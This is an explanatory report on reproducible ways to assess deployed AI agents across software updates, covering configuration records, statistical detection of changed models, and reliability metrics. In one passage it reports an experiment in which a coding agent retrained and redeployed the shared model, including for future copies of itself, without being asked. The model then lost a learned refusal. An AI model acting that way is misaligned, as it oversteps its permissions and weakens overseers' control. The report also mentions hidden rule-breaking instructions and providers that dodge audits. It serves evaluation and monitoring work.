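# Reproducible methods for assessing the trustworthiness of deployed AI agents across software updates

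## Why experience with one version of an agent is weak evidence about the next

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model uses tools over several steps to complete a task, such as looking up an airline booking, checking the fare conditions and issuing a refund. A chatbot that only explains the refund rules is not an agent. Companies update their agents often, and an update can change how an agent behaves without changing its name or appearance. Someone who learned when to trust the old version by watching it cannot assume that the new version will be reliable in the same situations. Assessing an agent across updates means finding out what people can rely on each new version to do, using methods that other evaluators can apply themselves.

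Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, quote OpenAI's description of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" beside one from Anthropic that stresses the model's control over its own steps and tools. Evaluators may therefore use one word for systems that need quite different tests. The disagreement may also confuse users. Lassiter and Bent point to a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and hesitated to instruct it because they could not tell how far it would go.

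### The refund agent and its parts

Suppose a hypothetical airline has a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. The agent uses a language model that the airline rents from another company. The airline's engineers have built a scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory and runs its steps. When a customer writes that a flight never left, the scaffold sends the message and the airline's instructions to the model. The model requests the booking, the scaffold fetches it, and the model compares it with the fare rules. The model then either calls the refund tool or hands the case to a person. The agent's permissions cap any refund at €400.

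The agent's configuration is everything that fixes its behaviour at a given time: model, settings, instructions, tools, memory, scaffold and permissions. A change to any of these is an update, even if nobody announces it and the customer sees the same chat window. For example, the model's maker may swap in a newer model, an engineer may reword one sentence about "exceptional circumstances", or the booking system may start returning dates in another format.

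Instructions can change especially fast. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of users' views on system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives a model), documents repeated changes within one week to the prompt behind xAI's "Ask Grok" function. Users may attribute to the model behavior that comes from these instructions, and so misjudge what it means when the model changes or stays the same.

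Trustworthiness here means how far evidence shows that people can rely on an agent to do a stated job within stated limits. No one can judge whether the refund agent is trustworthy until someone states its job. For example, the job might be to decide refund requests on the airline's own tickets up to €400, pay what the fare rules allow, and pass everything else to a person. The same agent might deserve trust for that job but none for rebooking a family through three airports. The evidence also always comes from a particular configuration of the agent.

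### How people generalize from what they have seen

Most users judge an agent by the behaviour they happen to have seen. Suppose a supervisor at the airline has read the agent's conversations every week since spring. She has learned that it handles cancelled flights almost perfectly but often miscalculates refunds on partly used tickets, so she checks those refunds by hand and lets the cancellations through. This is a sensible use of her time, but it assumes that the agent will handle new cases the way it handled the ones she has read.

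Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, named this kind of guess the human generalization function and measured it. The function takes a model's answer to one question and returns a person's belief that the model will answer another question correctly. In their survey, respondents estimated how likely a language model was to get a question right, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. The survey produced 18,972 pairs of before-and-after estimates.

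Beliefs did not change for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers ran the survey in stages. After each stage they trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change beliefs, and then sampled more of those pairs. The changes followed patterns. On a final set of 492 pairs, BERT distinguished the pairs that changed beliefs from the rest with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A baseline that used only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. The predicted probability of a change in belief was higher after a wrong answer, averaging 0.46, than after a right one, averaging 0.32. A wrong answer in chemistry was likely to change expectations about a question on metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom did little to change expectations about arithmetic.

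Such guesses work fairly well when people judge other people, but they can go wrong with language models, because a model's strengths need not cluster the way a person's do. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, a combination that would be rare in a human student. A user who tries both may use the first only for arithmetic and the second for all of mathematics. The second model then makes more mistakes in use, even though it is at least as good as the first on every question.

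To see whether this happens with real models, they scored eight of them against the beliefs people would form. For a belief *b* between 0 and 1, and an outcome *y* that is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score is *yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*). The first term rewards confidence in right answers, the second rewards doubt about wrong ones, and α sets the weight on wrong answers. An α of 1 corresponds to a user who relies on the model when at least 50% sure of it, and an α of 99 corresponds to one who wants to be at least 99% sure. GPT-4, the most capable model in the comparison, scored best at the 50% threshold, with 0.569. At the 99% threshold it scored worst, with 0.379, and the far weaker Alpaca scored best, with 0.392.

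The gap at the strict threshold is narrow, and the beliefs in this comparison came from BERT's predictions rather than from people deciding where to use a model. Developers have long since replaced all eight models, so the ranking is out of date. The reasoning behind it does not depend on those models, however. A system's performance in use depends partly on whether its errors occur where people expect them.

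Newer work suggests that people often still misjudge where an AI system is reliable. Leading systems match or exceed experts on many standardized tests but fail at some basic tasks, a profile that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if people cannot infer where it is reliable. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes human intuitions about how AI behaviour carries over from task to task as "dramatically off the mark". All of this concerns a single version. After an update, a user who relies on past experience is also inferring the new version's behaviour from the old one's, and may not know it.

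### When a more accurate system makes a worse team

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system that predicts with 95% accuracy whether a patient will soon be back in hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes new errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these errors, so she acts on some of the wrong predictions. The paper uses this example to argue that developers should judge an update by how it affects the joint performance of the person and the system.

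They took the idea of backward compatibility from software engineering, where a new version of a component is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Here the user's mental model, her sense of when to rely on the system, takes the place of the older program. An update is locally compatible with that mental model if, wherever she trusts the system and the old version was right, the new version is right too. It is globally compatible if the new version is right everywhere the old one was, whoever is using it. Since few updates meet that standard, Bansal and colleagues also define a compatibility score: of the cases the old version got right, the share that the new version gets right as well. (A case that falls out of that share is what later research calls a negative flip.)

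In a game designed to test this idea, paid online workers labelled 150 objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI named Marvin that was right 80% of the time. A worker could accept Marvin's advice, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, or compute the answer, which was always correct but earned nothing. At 80% accuracy, accepting every time earns 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object on average, the same as never accepting. The only way to make money was to learn when Marvin was wrong, for example on objects that were both blue and square.

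Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some workers, it kept making errors on the same kind of object. Others got a compatible update, which limited the errors to a subset of the old ones, such as small blue squares, so Marvin was still reliable wherever they had learned to trust it. A third group got an incompatible update, which introduced errors on objects Marvin had previously labelled correctly. The compatible update raised the team's earnings, but the incompatible one pushed them below those of teams that received no update, even though Marvin was more accurate, because workers had to relearn which objects it got wrong. Performance stabilized after the disruption, but workers in the game found out immediately whether each decision was right, which a supervisor of refunds usually does not.

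Incompatible updates are also easy to produce by accident. Bansal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict reoffending, credit default and death in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. More data improved performance in all six comparisons, yet the new classifiers got wrong between 24% and 60% of the cases the old ones had got right (compatibility scores of 0.76 to 0.40). Penalizing new errors during training raised compatibility with little loss of accuracy at first, but larger gains in compatibility reduced accuracy more. An airline that rents a model can't apply this penalty because it doesn't control the training, so it can only measure the compatibility of the updates it receives.

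The refund agent shows how the arithmetic can work out. Suppose the airline runs both versions on the same 1,000 requests.

| Requests (invented figures) | Old version correct | New version correct | Does the supervisor check them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 cancelled flights | 891 | 873 | No |
| 100 partly used tickets | 60 | 95 | Yes |
| All 1,000 | 951 (95.1%) | 968 (96.8%) | |

The new version is better overall and far better on the hard cases, but the supervisor was already catching the errors on partly used tickets. The mistakes that reach customers are those on cancelled flights, and they rise from 9 to 27. If 25 of the 951 requests that the old version got right now go wrong, the compatibility score is still 926/951, or 97.4%. A single score for the whole update doesn't show that 24 of those 25 new errors are on cancelled flights, which nobody checks.

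### Whether people notice, and what they do then

The supervisor may not notice that the agent has changed, and so may not know to judge it afresh. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) had 252 people search for matches to American Civil War portraits using one of two face-recognition models, released four years apart. The model could switch or stay the same from one search to the next, and after each search participants judged whether it had switched. They were right in 48.87% of 1,764 comparisons, about what guessing would give. They reported a change in 57% of cases where there had been one and 62% where there had not. The researchers had asked participants to look for a difference, and the difference was large. The old model returned about 378 candidates per search on average, and the new one about 20.

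Participants nevertheless rated the newer model as more accurate, at 33.6 against 18.3 for the older one on a scale from −100 to 100. Impressions pooled over two thousand searches gave some information about quality, but they did not help individuals notice the switch.

Announcing the update solves only part of the problem. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 participants corrected a simple software agent as it collected coloured balls on a grid and avoided lava. The agent received an update after each of five rounds of corrections, and the researchers told participants that updates could make it worse. One group then saw the old and new versions side by side on the board they had just corrected, where the update was most likely to look good. Another group saw them on whichever board produced the largest difference in score. When the update had made the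 agent worse across a fixed set of 18 boards, the first group chose the better version only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance, while the second group did so 72.7% of the time.

Solomon and colleagues attribute such errors to a habit of assuming that updates are improvements, and they cite earlier research in which users often kept their trust when an update reduced performance. Their experiment is consistent with this, but it used a grid game with no domain experts among the players, conditions quite different from those at a working airline.

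Experiments from 2026 offer indirect evidence. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people one AI assistant for three unrelated tasks, with its accuracy fixed at 30%, 60% and 90%. People's beliefs partly carried over between tasks. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task went with a starting belief about 3 points higher in the next. Within a task, people moved towards the evidence at roughly half the rate prescribed by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. A reanalysis of the same data, *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), complicates the second result. It found that 67.3% of belief reports did not change at all after feedback, while those that did came close to the Bayesian rate. Some of the unchanged reports may be due to rounding or fatigue with the slider.

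These two papers tested whether expectations carry over between tasks, not between versions. But if people carry expectations between visibly different tasks, they probably also keep them when an updated agent looks the same as before. Even a supervisor who reasons perfectly can still misjudge the agent if they don't know about the update. If they have seen 891 correct decisions in 900 cancellations from the old version, and then see 97 in 100 from the new one, they will pool the results and estimate the agent's reliability at 988 in 1,000, or 98.8%, when it is now 97%.

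People do notice some changes. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) traces Reddit users' anger after OpenAI's forced move to GPT-5, and their later recovery. But that was a conspicuous change to a famous product, and users' annoyance is a poor measure of whether refunds are correct. News of an upgrade can also do harm. In the theoretical model of *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people who overestimate what a larger AI can do reduce their own effort and oversight. None of these studies had people work with a tool-using agent for months and then replaced it without notice, so the size of the effect for something like the refund agent is unknown.

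### What an assessment has to supply

The supervisor's knowledge is useful, and informal impressions sometimes catch faults that metrics miss. But nobody else can check her knowledge, and after an update she cannot easily check it herself. A result is repeatable if the same evaluator gets it again, and reproducible if a different evaluator does. Suppose she runs the agent on 200 fixed requests and finds 184 correct, then repeats the test the next day and finds 185. Her result is close to repeatable. If an outside auditor independently runs the agent using her requests and grading rules and finds 183, the result is also reproducible. Repeatability alone would not show much, since she might apply the same private notion of a fair refund on both days.

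In everyday use, April's customers do not return in June with the same requests, and by then the old version may be gone. The reviewer's experience is also selective, and the update makes it more misleading. She reads the cases involving partly used tickets, where the new version does better, so each week she sees an apparent improvement. An assessment has to include the cases that people have stopped checking. It also has to give both versions the same requests, which is how Solomon and colleagues could find the boards where the two versions differed most. Finally, it needs a written rule for what counts as a correct refund, so that a second person can grade the results without asking the first.

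No settled standard yet covers all this. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought comments on draft guidance until the end of March 2026, the US standards institute NIST says that consistent practices for the validity, transparency and reproducibility of AI evaluations are "only beginning to emerge". The first requirement is to record the exact configuration being tested. If the auditor finds 150 correct refunds where the supervisor found 184, and neither has recorded the configuration, they cannot tell whether one of them made a mistake or whether they tested two different agents.

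## Recording what is being tested and detecting unannounced changes

A product name is not enough to identify what an evaluator tested. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code, the company's programming agent, that worsened its work for some users in March and April 2026. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which sets how long the model thinks, because long pauses made the program look frozen. Three weeks later it shipped a feature meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. On 16 April the company added an instruction limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words. Weeks of internal testing had shown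 no harm from this instruction, but one evaluation in a broader set run later showed a 3% drop in scores.

Anthropic had reversed all three changes by 20 April. An evaluator who tested Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6 on 3 March, 10 March and 17 April would have tested three different agents, so the product name and model name together were not enough to identify the agent. Software that sent requests directly to Opus 4.6 through its application programming interface (API) had none of these problems.

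### The configuration record

A configuration record describes how the agent was set up during a test in enough detail for another evaluator to reproduce the setup. The airline's record might look like this.

| Field | Entry for the refund agent (invented) | What could change unnoticed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | skylark-4-2026-08-11, as returned by the API | A newer model under the same family name |
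| Serving provider | The model maker's own API, European region | A fault on one company's servers |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.2, reasoning effort "medium", at most 2,000 tokens per reply | A default value |
| Instructions | Refund prompt, version 31, with checksum | One reworded sentence |
| Scaffold | Version 5.2.0; hands the case to a person after 12 steps | How much of the conversation the model sees |
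| Tools | Booking lookup 2.3, refund tool 1.7, fare rules of 1 September | A date format or a fare rule |
| Memory | 212 stored notes, with a saved copy | What the agent has picked up from past cases |
| Permissions | Refunds up to €400; may write notes; may not edit its instructions or choose its model | What the agent can do, including to itself |

Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, which is a word or piece of a word. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents. It changes if anyone alters even a single character, so two evaluators can confirm that they used the same instructions by comparing checksums instead of every line.

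The entries should be actual values, because "default effort" would have described Claude Code equally well on 3 March and 10 March. It is also safer for the test harness, the software that runs the agent on the test tasks, to write a new record each time, because a person filling in a form may copy last week's. The airline should enter "unknown" for anything it can't find out, such as which chips the model runs on. Matching records rule out many of the differences that the airline can control, but results may still differ because an agent can handle the same request differently from run to run.

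### What fixing the model identifier secures

Many providers offer a dated or numbered identifier for each model as well as a general name. The airline can therefore request a specific version, such as skylark-4-2026-08-11, instead of the latest Skylark. Engineers call this pinning. It lets the airline, rather than the model's maker, decide when to change models, at least until the maker withdraws that version. However, pinning covers only one row of the table, and all three of Claude Code's problems arose in other rows.

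Pinning also can't prevent faults on the provider's servers. Anthropic's September 2025 report *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such faults. On 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. A separate misconfiguration made some models occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. New code also triggered a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

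The misrouting affected platforms and users unevenly. The wrong servers received at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and less than 0.0004% on Google's, so two evaluators using the same model identifier in the same week could have obtained different results. If one of a user's requests reached the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the degradation, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes, and the company's privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

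A vendor can also retire a pinned model. GitHub removed three models from Copilot, its coding assistant, on 16 November 2026 and will remove seven more in December, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements*. The replacements become available by default unless an organization's administrator has turned that setting off. Anyone who relied on a retired model has to switch to another one, even if they haven't tested it.

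The replacement may not last long either. When GitHub (2026) retired a batch of models on 1 September, its suggested alternatives included Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Two days later GitHub scheduled Opus 4.7 for removal on 2 October, and on 19 October it removed Gemini 3.7 Flash. A team that switched to Gemini on the first day could use it for 48 days before having to assess another model. If an airline assesses each model for two months before trusting it with refunds, a schedule like this would remove each model before the airline finished assessing it.

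### Agents that alter their own configuration

An agent can also change without any engineer modifying it. Wang (2026), in *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?*, points out that an agent can improve without a new model, for instance by learning to choose the right tool. It can also get worse. Suppose the refund agent keeps notes on past cases, and one note records that a supervisor paid a full refund to a customer with a doctor's letter. A month later the agent may be applying that note to everyone who mentions an illness. Its model, instructions and scaffold are unchanged, but it now follows a different refund policy.

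The airline should therefore save a copy of the memory before a test and restore it before each run, so that one test case can't influence the next. It also needs to test with the memory the agent has built up in use, because an agent with an empty memory may behave differently from the one customers have been writing to since spring.

Some agents can change the model itself. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes controlled experiments with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. The same model powered both a coding agent and an application that translated plain requests into an invented query language. The application initially got every held-out test query wrong. The researchers told the agent that users were receiving incorrect answers and asked it to make the system handle the queries correctly.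 They never mentioned training, but the agent had access to the application's code, the model's parameters, training tools and the means to deploy a new version.

The agent identified the shared model as the source of the problem, trained it further and deployed the new version for both the application and future instances of itself. Agents were more likely to propose this when they had the training tools and parameters, and less likely when the application offered a clear fix. They were less reliable at completing the whole update than at proposing it. The experiments also showed that a model updated this way could memorize sensitive information and reproduce it later, and could lose a refusal it had learned.

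The refund agent can't retrain the model that the airline rents, but it could switch to a different one if it had permission to edit its scaffold's settings. The permissions field should therefore cover what the agent can change about itself as well as what it can do for customers. A company that hosts its own model can also compare the model file's checksum with the recorded one before every test.

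### Detecting a change in a rented model

The airline cannot compute a checksum for a model that runs on someone else's servers. It can only send the model requests and compare the answers with earlier ones. Answers vary by chance even when the model has not changed, so researchers use a statistical test. They assume that the old and new answers come from the same distribution, and they infer a change if the observed difference would be very unlikely under that assumption.

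Model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced in 2025, needs only the text of the answers. The evaluator sends the same prompts on two dates and measures how similar any two answers are by comparing them character by character. The test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, combines three averages:

MMD² = (similarity within the old set) + (similarity within the new set) − 2 × (similarity between the sets)

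If nothing has changed, an old and a new answer are on average as similar as two old ones, and the result is close to zero. To decide whether a larger value is significant, the evaluator shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and counts how often the shuffled sets produce a value at least as large. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method, comparing features of the text such as sentiment and range of vocabulary.

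The rank-based uniformity test can check whether a provider is serving the open-weight model it advertises. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send 100 ordinary prompts to the API once each, and run each prompt 100 times on a trusted local copy of the model. They score every answer by how far down the local model's list of likely next tokens its words fall on average, using a logarithmic scale. They then calculate *r*, the share of the local answers that score lower than the API's answer, breaking ties at random. If the two models are the same, the 100 values of *r* should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from that:

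ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎]²

Here *n* is the number of prompts and *r*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest value. The test needs only 100 short API calls, plus 10,000 answers from the local copy. An airline that rents a closed model has no local copy, so it can't use this test.

Zhu and colleagues measured detection power by having a substitute model answer anywhere from none to all of the requests and averaging the probability of detection over that range. A useless test would score about 0.05, its false-alarm rate. The rank-based test scored between 0.39 and 0.64 against substitutes compressed to 4 bits per parameter, a common way to cut costs. Model equality testing scored between 0.21 and 0.63 with the same number of API calls. Neither test could reliably detect the milder 8-bit compression. The rank-based test was much better at detecting hidden instructions designed to make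 the model break its rules, scoring 0.86 to 0.90.

Log probabilities allow a much cheaper test. Before choosing a token, a model assigns a probability to every possible one, and some APIs report the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. The reported numbers fluctuate slightly between identical requests, partly because servers process requests in batches. The researchers therefore average each token's log probability over ten requests from each date, and take the mean absolute difference:

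S = (1/*m*) Σ |*ā*ᵢ(old) − *ā*ᵢ(new)|

Here *m* is the number of distinct tokens in the two sets of replies, and *ā*ᵢ is the average log probability of token *i*. Shuffling the replies again shows how large *S* can get by chance.

TinyChange is a benchmark for comparing detection methods on small, graded changes to open-weight models. It contains 290 variants of five models, with changes that include a single step of further training, random noise in the parameters, and the removal of some parameters. Tracking log probabilities could reliably detect the removal of about one parameter in a thousand, while model equality testing could do so only when half were removed. All the methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a light form of further training that changes the parameters very little.

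The same researchers then tracked 189 live endpoints, each a model served by a particular provider, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models, and none on the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI. No independent record existed to confirm the suspected changes. They report that two providers didn't reply to them and two others declined to share details. The airline's main obstacle is access, since only 23% of reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to model providers, returned log probabilities.

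B3IT, a method from many of the same researchers, gets comparable sensitivity from output tokens alone. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for border inputs, on which two or more tokens are almost tied for first place. Their analysis shows why these inputs are so informative. For a small change to the model, the strength of the signal relative to chance variation is

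SNR² = (1/τ²) *h*ᵀ*J*ᵀΣ*Jh*

where τ is the temperature, *h* is the direction in which the parameters moved, *J* is how strongly the parameters affect each token's score, and Σ is how widely the output is spread over different tokens. If one token is clearly ahead, lowering the temperature shrinks Σ faster than τ², and the signal vanishes because the model gives the same answer before and after. If two tokens are tied, Σ stays above zero while 1/τ² grows without limit, so even a tiny change can tip the balance.

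To find border inputs, the evaluator sends very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. The evaluator then records 50 replies to each of five border inputs and later checks each input with three new requests. The test measures change by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each token's old and new shares, averaged over the inputs. If one input originally gave "yes" and "no" 25 times each and now gives "yes" three times, its distance is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. An unchanged model would give three identical answers to such an input a quarter of the time, so this result on one input is weak evidence of a change. An unchanged model would give three identical answers on each of five such inputs only about once in a thousand checks.

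In a 23-day trial on 53 live endpoints, B3IT found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect of requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to an entirely different model. A customer who had pinned the old identifier would have received responses from the new model. However, B3IT found border inputs on at most 78% of 131 endpoints, nearly all chosen for their low price, and it failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning.

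The two papers by Chauvin and colleagues give yearly costs for hourly tracking at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. Their detection score is the probability that a changed model produces a larger statistic than an unchanged one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Paper | Method | What the API must return | Cost per year | TinyChange score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauvin and colleagues (2025) | Model equality testing | Text | $146 | 0.67 |
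| | 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | Text | $332 | 0.88 |
| | Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Chauvin and colleagues (2026) | Model equality testing at temperature 0 | Text | $67 | 0.88 |
| | B3IT | Text | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The papers' costs are not directly comparable. The 2025 figures cover one request per prompt each hour, while the B3IT figure covers all 15 requests of a complete check. The papers also used different models and variants. None of the models had more than 9 billion parameters, so detection rates for a leading commercial model could be quite different.

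### What an alarm means

These tests show that something changed, but not whether the agent became less trustworthy. Some changes are too trivial to affect a refund decision, for example. When Zhu and colleagues tested a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service, the maximum mean discrepancy test reported a difference in every trial because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. Once they restored the space, the detection rate fell to 21%.

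Tests can also miss changes that matter. Tests of the model's API would not have caught the changes to Claude Code, because the API had not changed. Intermittent faults are also easy to miss. The routing error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, so a rank-based test with 100 requests would have encountered it less than once on average. A dishonest provider could also recognize test requests and send them to the original model, which is one reason Zhu and colleagues use ordinary prompts.

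Knowing when to look more closely is still worth a few dollars a year. If the airline gets an alarm, it should enter the date in the configuration record and keep the results from before and after separate until it has rerun its refund tests. The supervisor can't tell from the alarm alone whether refund requests for cancelled flights are still safe to let through.

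## Turning trustworthiness into quantities that can be measured

Suppose the airline is choosing between two refund agents, each of which decides 80% of its test requests correctly. The first gets the same 80% right every time and always fails the rest. The second has an 80% chance of getting each request right. The airline can find out which requests the first agent fails and send those to a person. It can't do this with the second agent, because any request may go wrong. A customer who asks the second agent twice may also get two different answers.

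The two agents have the same average success rate but differ in pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* independent runs of the same task, averaged over the tasks. For the first agent, pass^5 is 0.80, because it succeeds every time on 8 tasks in 10. For the second, it is 0.8⁵, or 0.33, because each run of any task has a 0.8 chance of success.

The measure comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark by Yao and colleagues in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Researchers who study code generation already used pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several attempts and keep one that works, but an airline pays whatever refund the agent first decides on. The two measures can rank agents in opposite orders. For example, pass@5 ranks the second refund agent higher, at more than 0.999 compared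 with 0.80 for the first.

To estimate pass^k, an evaluator runs each task *n* times, counts the successes *c*, and calculates C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With 9 successes in 10 runs, the estimate of pass^5 is 126/252, or 0.50. Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power instead gives 0.59, and this shortcut overstates pass^k on average. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks, each run 20 times, sets out both calculations. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) provides uncertainty estimates for pass^k, pass@k and the average.

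*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, points out that the result predicts new runs only if the runs are independent and the configuration stays fixed. If the developer changes the model after the fourth of eight runs, pass^8 describes neither version. Many evaluators don't have enough runs to calculate it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes related research for reporting only average success, too often from a single run. With one run per task, the airline's two agents would look alike.

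### Four dimensions of reliability

Repeated success is only one part of reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) identified four concerns that recur, under different names, in how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and industrial processes. Consistency means the agent behaves the same way under the same conditions. Robustness means it keeps working when a tool fails, a date format changes or a customer words a request differently. Predictability means its stated confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. Safety covers how often it breaks its rules and how much harm results.

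They turned these concerns into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better. In the table, *p̂* is the share of a task's runs that succeeded, *c* is the agent's stated confidence, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

| Metric | Formula | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: outcomes | Average over tasks of (2*p̂* − 1)² | Run each task several times |
| Consistency: types of action | 1 − average Jensen–Shannon divergence (a distance between two distributions) | Compare how often each pair of runs used each type of action |
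| Consistency: order of actions | 1 − average edit distance | Count the changes needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into another's, divided by the longer sequence's length |
| Consistency: resources | exp(−average of standard deviation ÷ mean) | Record cost, time and number of calls in each run |
| Robustness: faults | Accuracy with faults ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 | Make some tool calls time out or return errors |
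| Robustness: environment | Accuracy after changes ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 | Rename data fields and change date formats |
| Robustness: prompts | Accuracy on paraphrases ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 | Reword the instructions without changing their meaning |
| Predictability: calibration | 1 − average gap between confidence and accuracy | Group tasks by stated confidence and weight each group by its size |
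| Predictability: discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had higher confidence | Compare every success with every failure |
| Predictability: Brier score | 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)² | Compare confidence with the outcome on each task |
| Safety: compliance | Share of tasks with no violation | Have an AI judge check each run against a list of rules |
| Safety: harm | 1 − average severity among tasks with violations | Weight the worst violation in each task as 0.25, 0.5 or 1 |

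Outcome consistency is calculated from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, *p̂*(1 − *p̂*), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when an agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score of (2*p̂* − 1)². The first refund agent scores 1.00 because its failures are as consistent as its successes, and the second scores 0.36. An agent that gets everything wrong would also score 1.00, so the metric is of little use unless accuracy is reported with it. The robustness ratios also need to be read alongside accuracy, because an agent that is right half the time, with or without faults, gets a perfect score.

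An agent can also score well on one predictability metric and poorly on another. Suppose the refund agent states its confidence in 100 decisions (all figures invented). It is 90% confident in 60 of them and gets 48 right, and 60% confident in the other 40 and gets 24 right. Its confidence is 10 points too high in the larger group and exactly right in the smaller one, so calibration is 1 − (0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0) = 0.94. But discrimination, which measures how well its confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones, is only 0.62 (counting ties as half), where 0.5 is chance. A supervisor who checked only the low-confidence decisions would miss 12 of the 28 errors. One minus the Brier score, which reflects both properties, is 0.80.

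Rabanser and colleagues average the metrics within each dimension, except that the Brier score alone stands for predictability. The two action metrics together count as one. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The safety score is separate:

Safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm)

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. The overall score excludes safety, which is treated as a hard constraint instead, because the worst violations are rare and an average would hide them. For example, an agent with 0.80 for consistency, 0.80 for predictability and 0.95 for robustness has an overall score of 0.85. If it also makes a catastrophic mistake in 1% of tasks and breaks no other rules, its safety score is 0.99. Including safety in the average would raise the overall score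 to about 0.89.

The severity weights also involve judgment. The AI judge rates each error from 0 to 10, and its instructions describe errors rated 6 to 8, such as exposing personal data, as high severity. But the harm metric treats that range as medium, with a weight of 0.5. An airline might reasonably give a leaked passport number the full weight.

Other papers change the set of dimensions or omit an overall score. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability for systems that retain memory or act on their surroundings. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps all metrics separate and recommends setting a minimum for each before the runs begin. Separate minimums are safer for the refund agent, because a good score for steady costs should not offset wrong payments.

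### How readers corrected the consistency formula

The first published version of the outcome-consistency formula was wrong. It divided the variance among a task's runs by the largest variance possible at that task's success rate, *p̂*(1 − *p̂*), and subtracted the result from 1. But it used the sample variance, which corrects for small samples by multiplying the observed variance by *K*/(*K* − 1), where *K* is the number of runs. With five runs, every task with mixed results got 1 − 5/4 = −0.25, which the formula replaced with 0, so an agent that succeeded in four of the five runs scored the same as one that succeeded in two.

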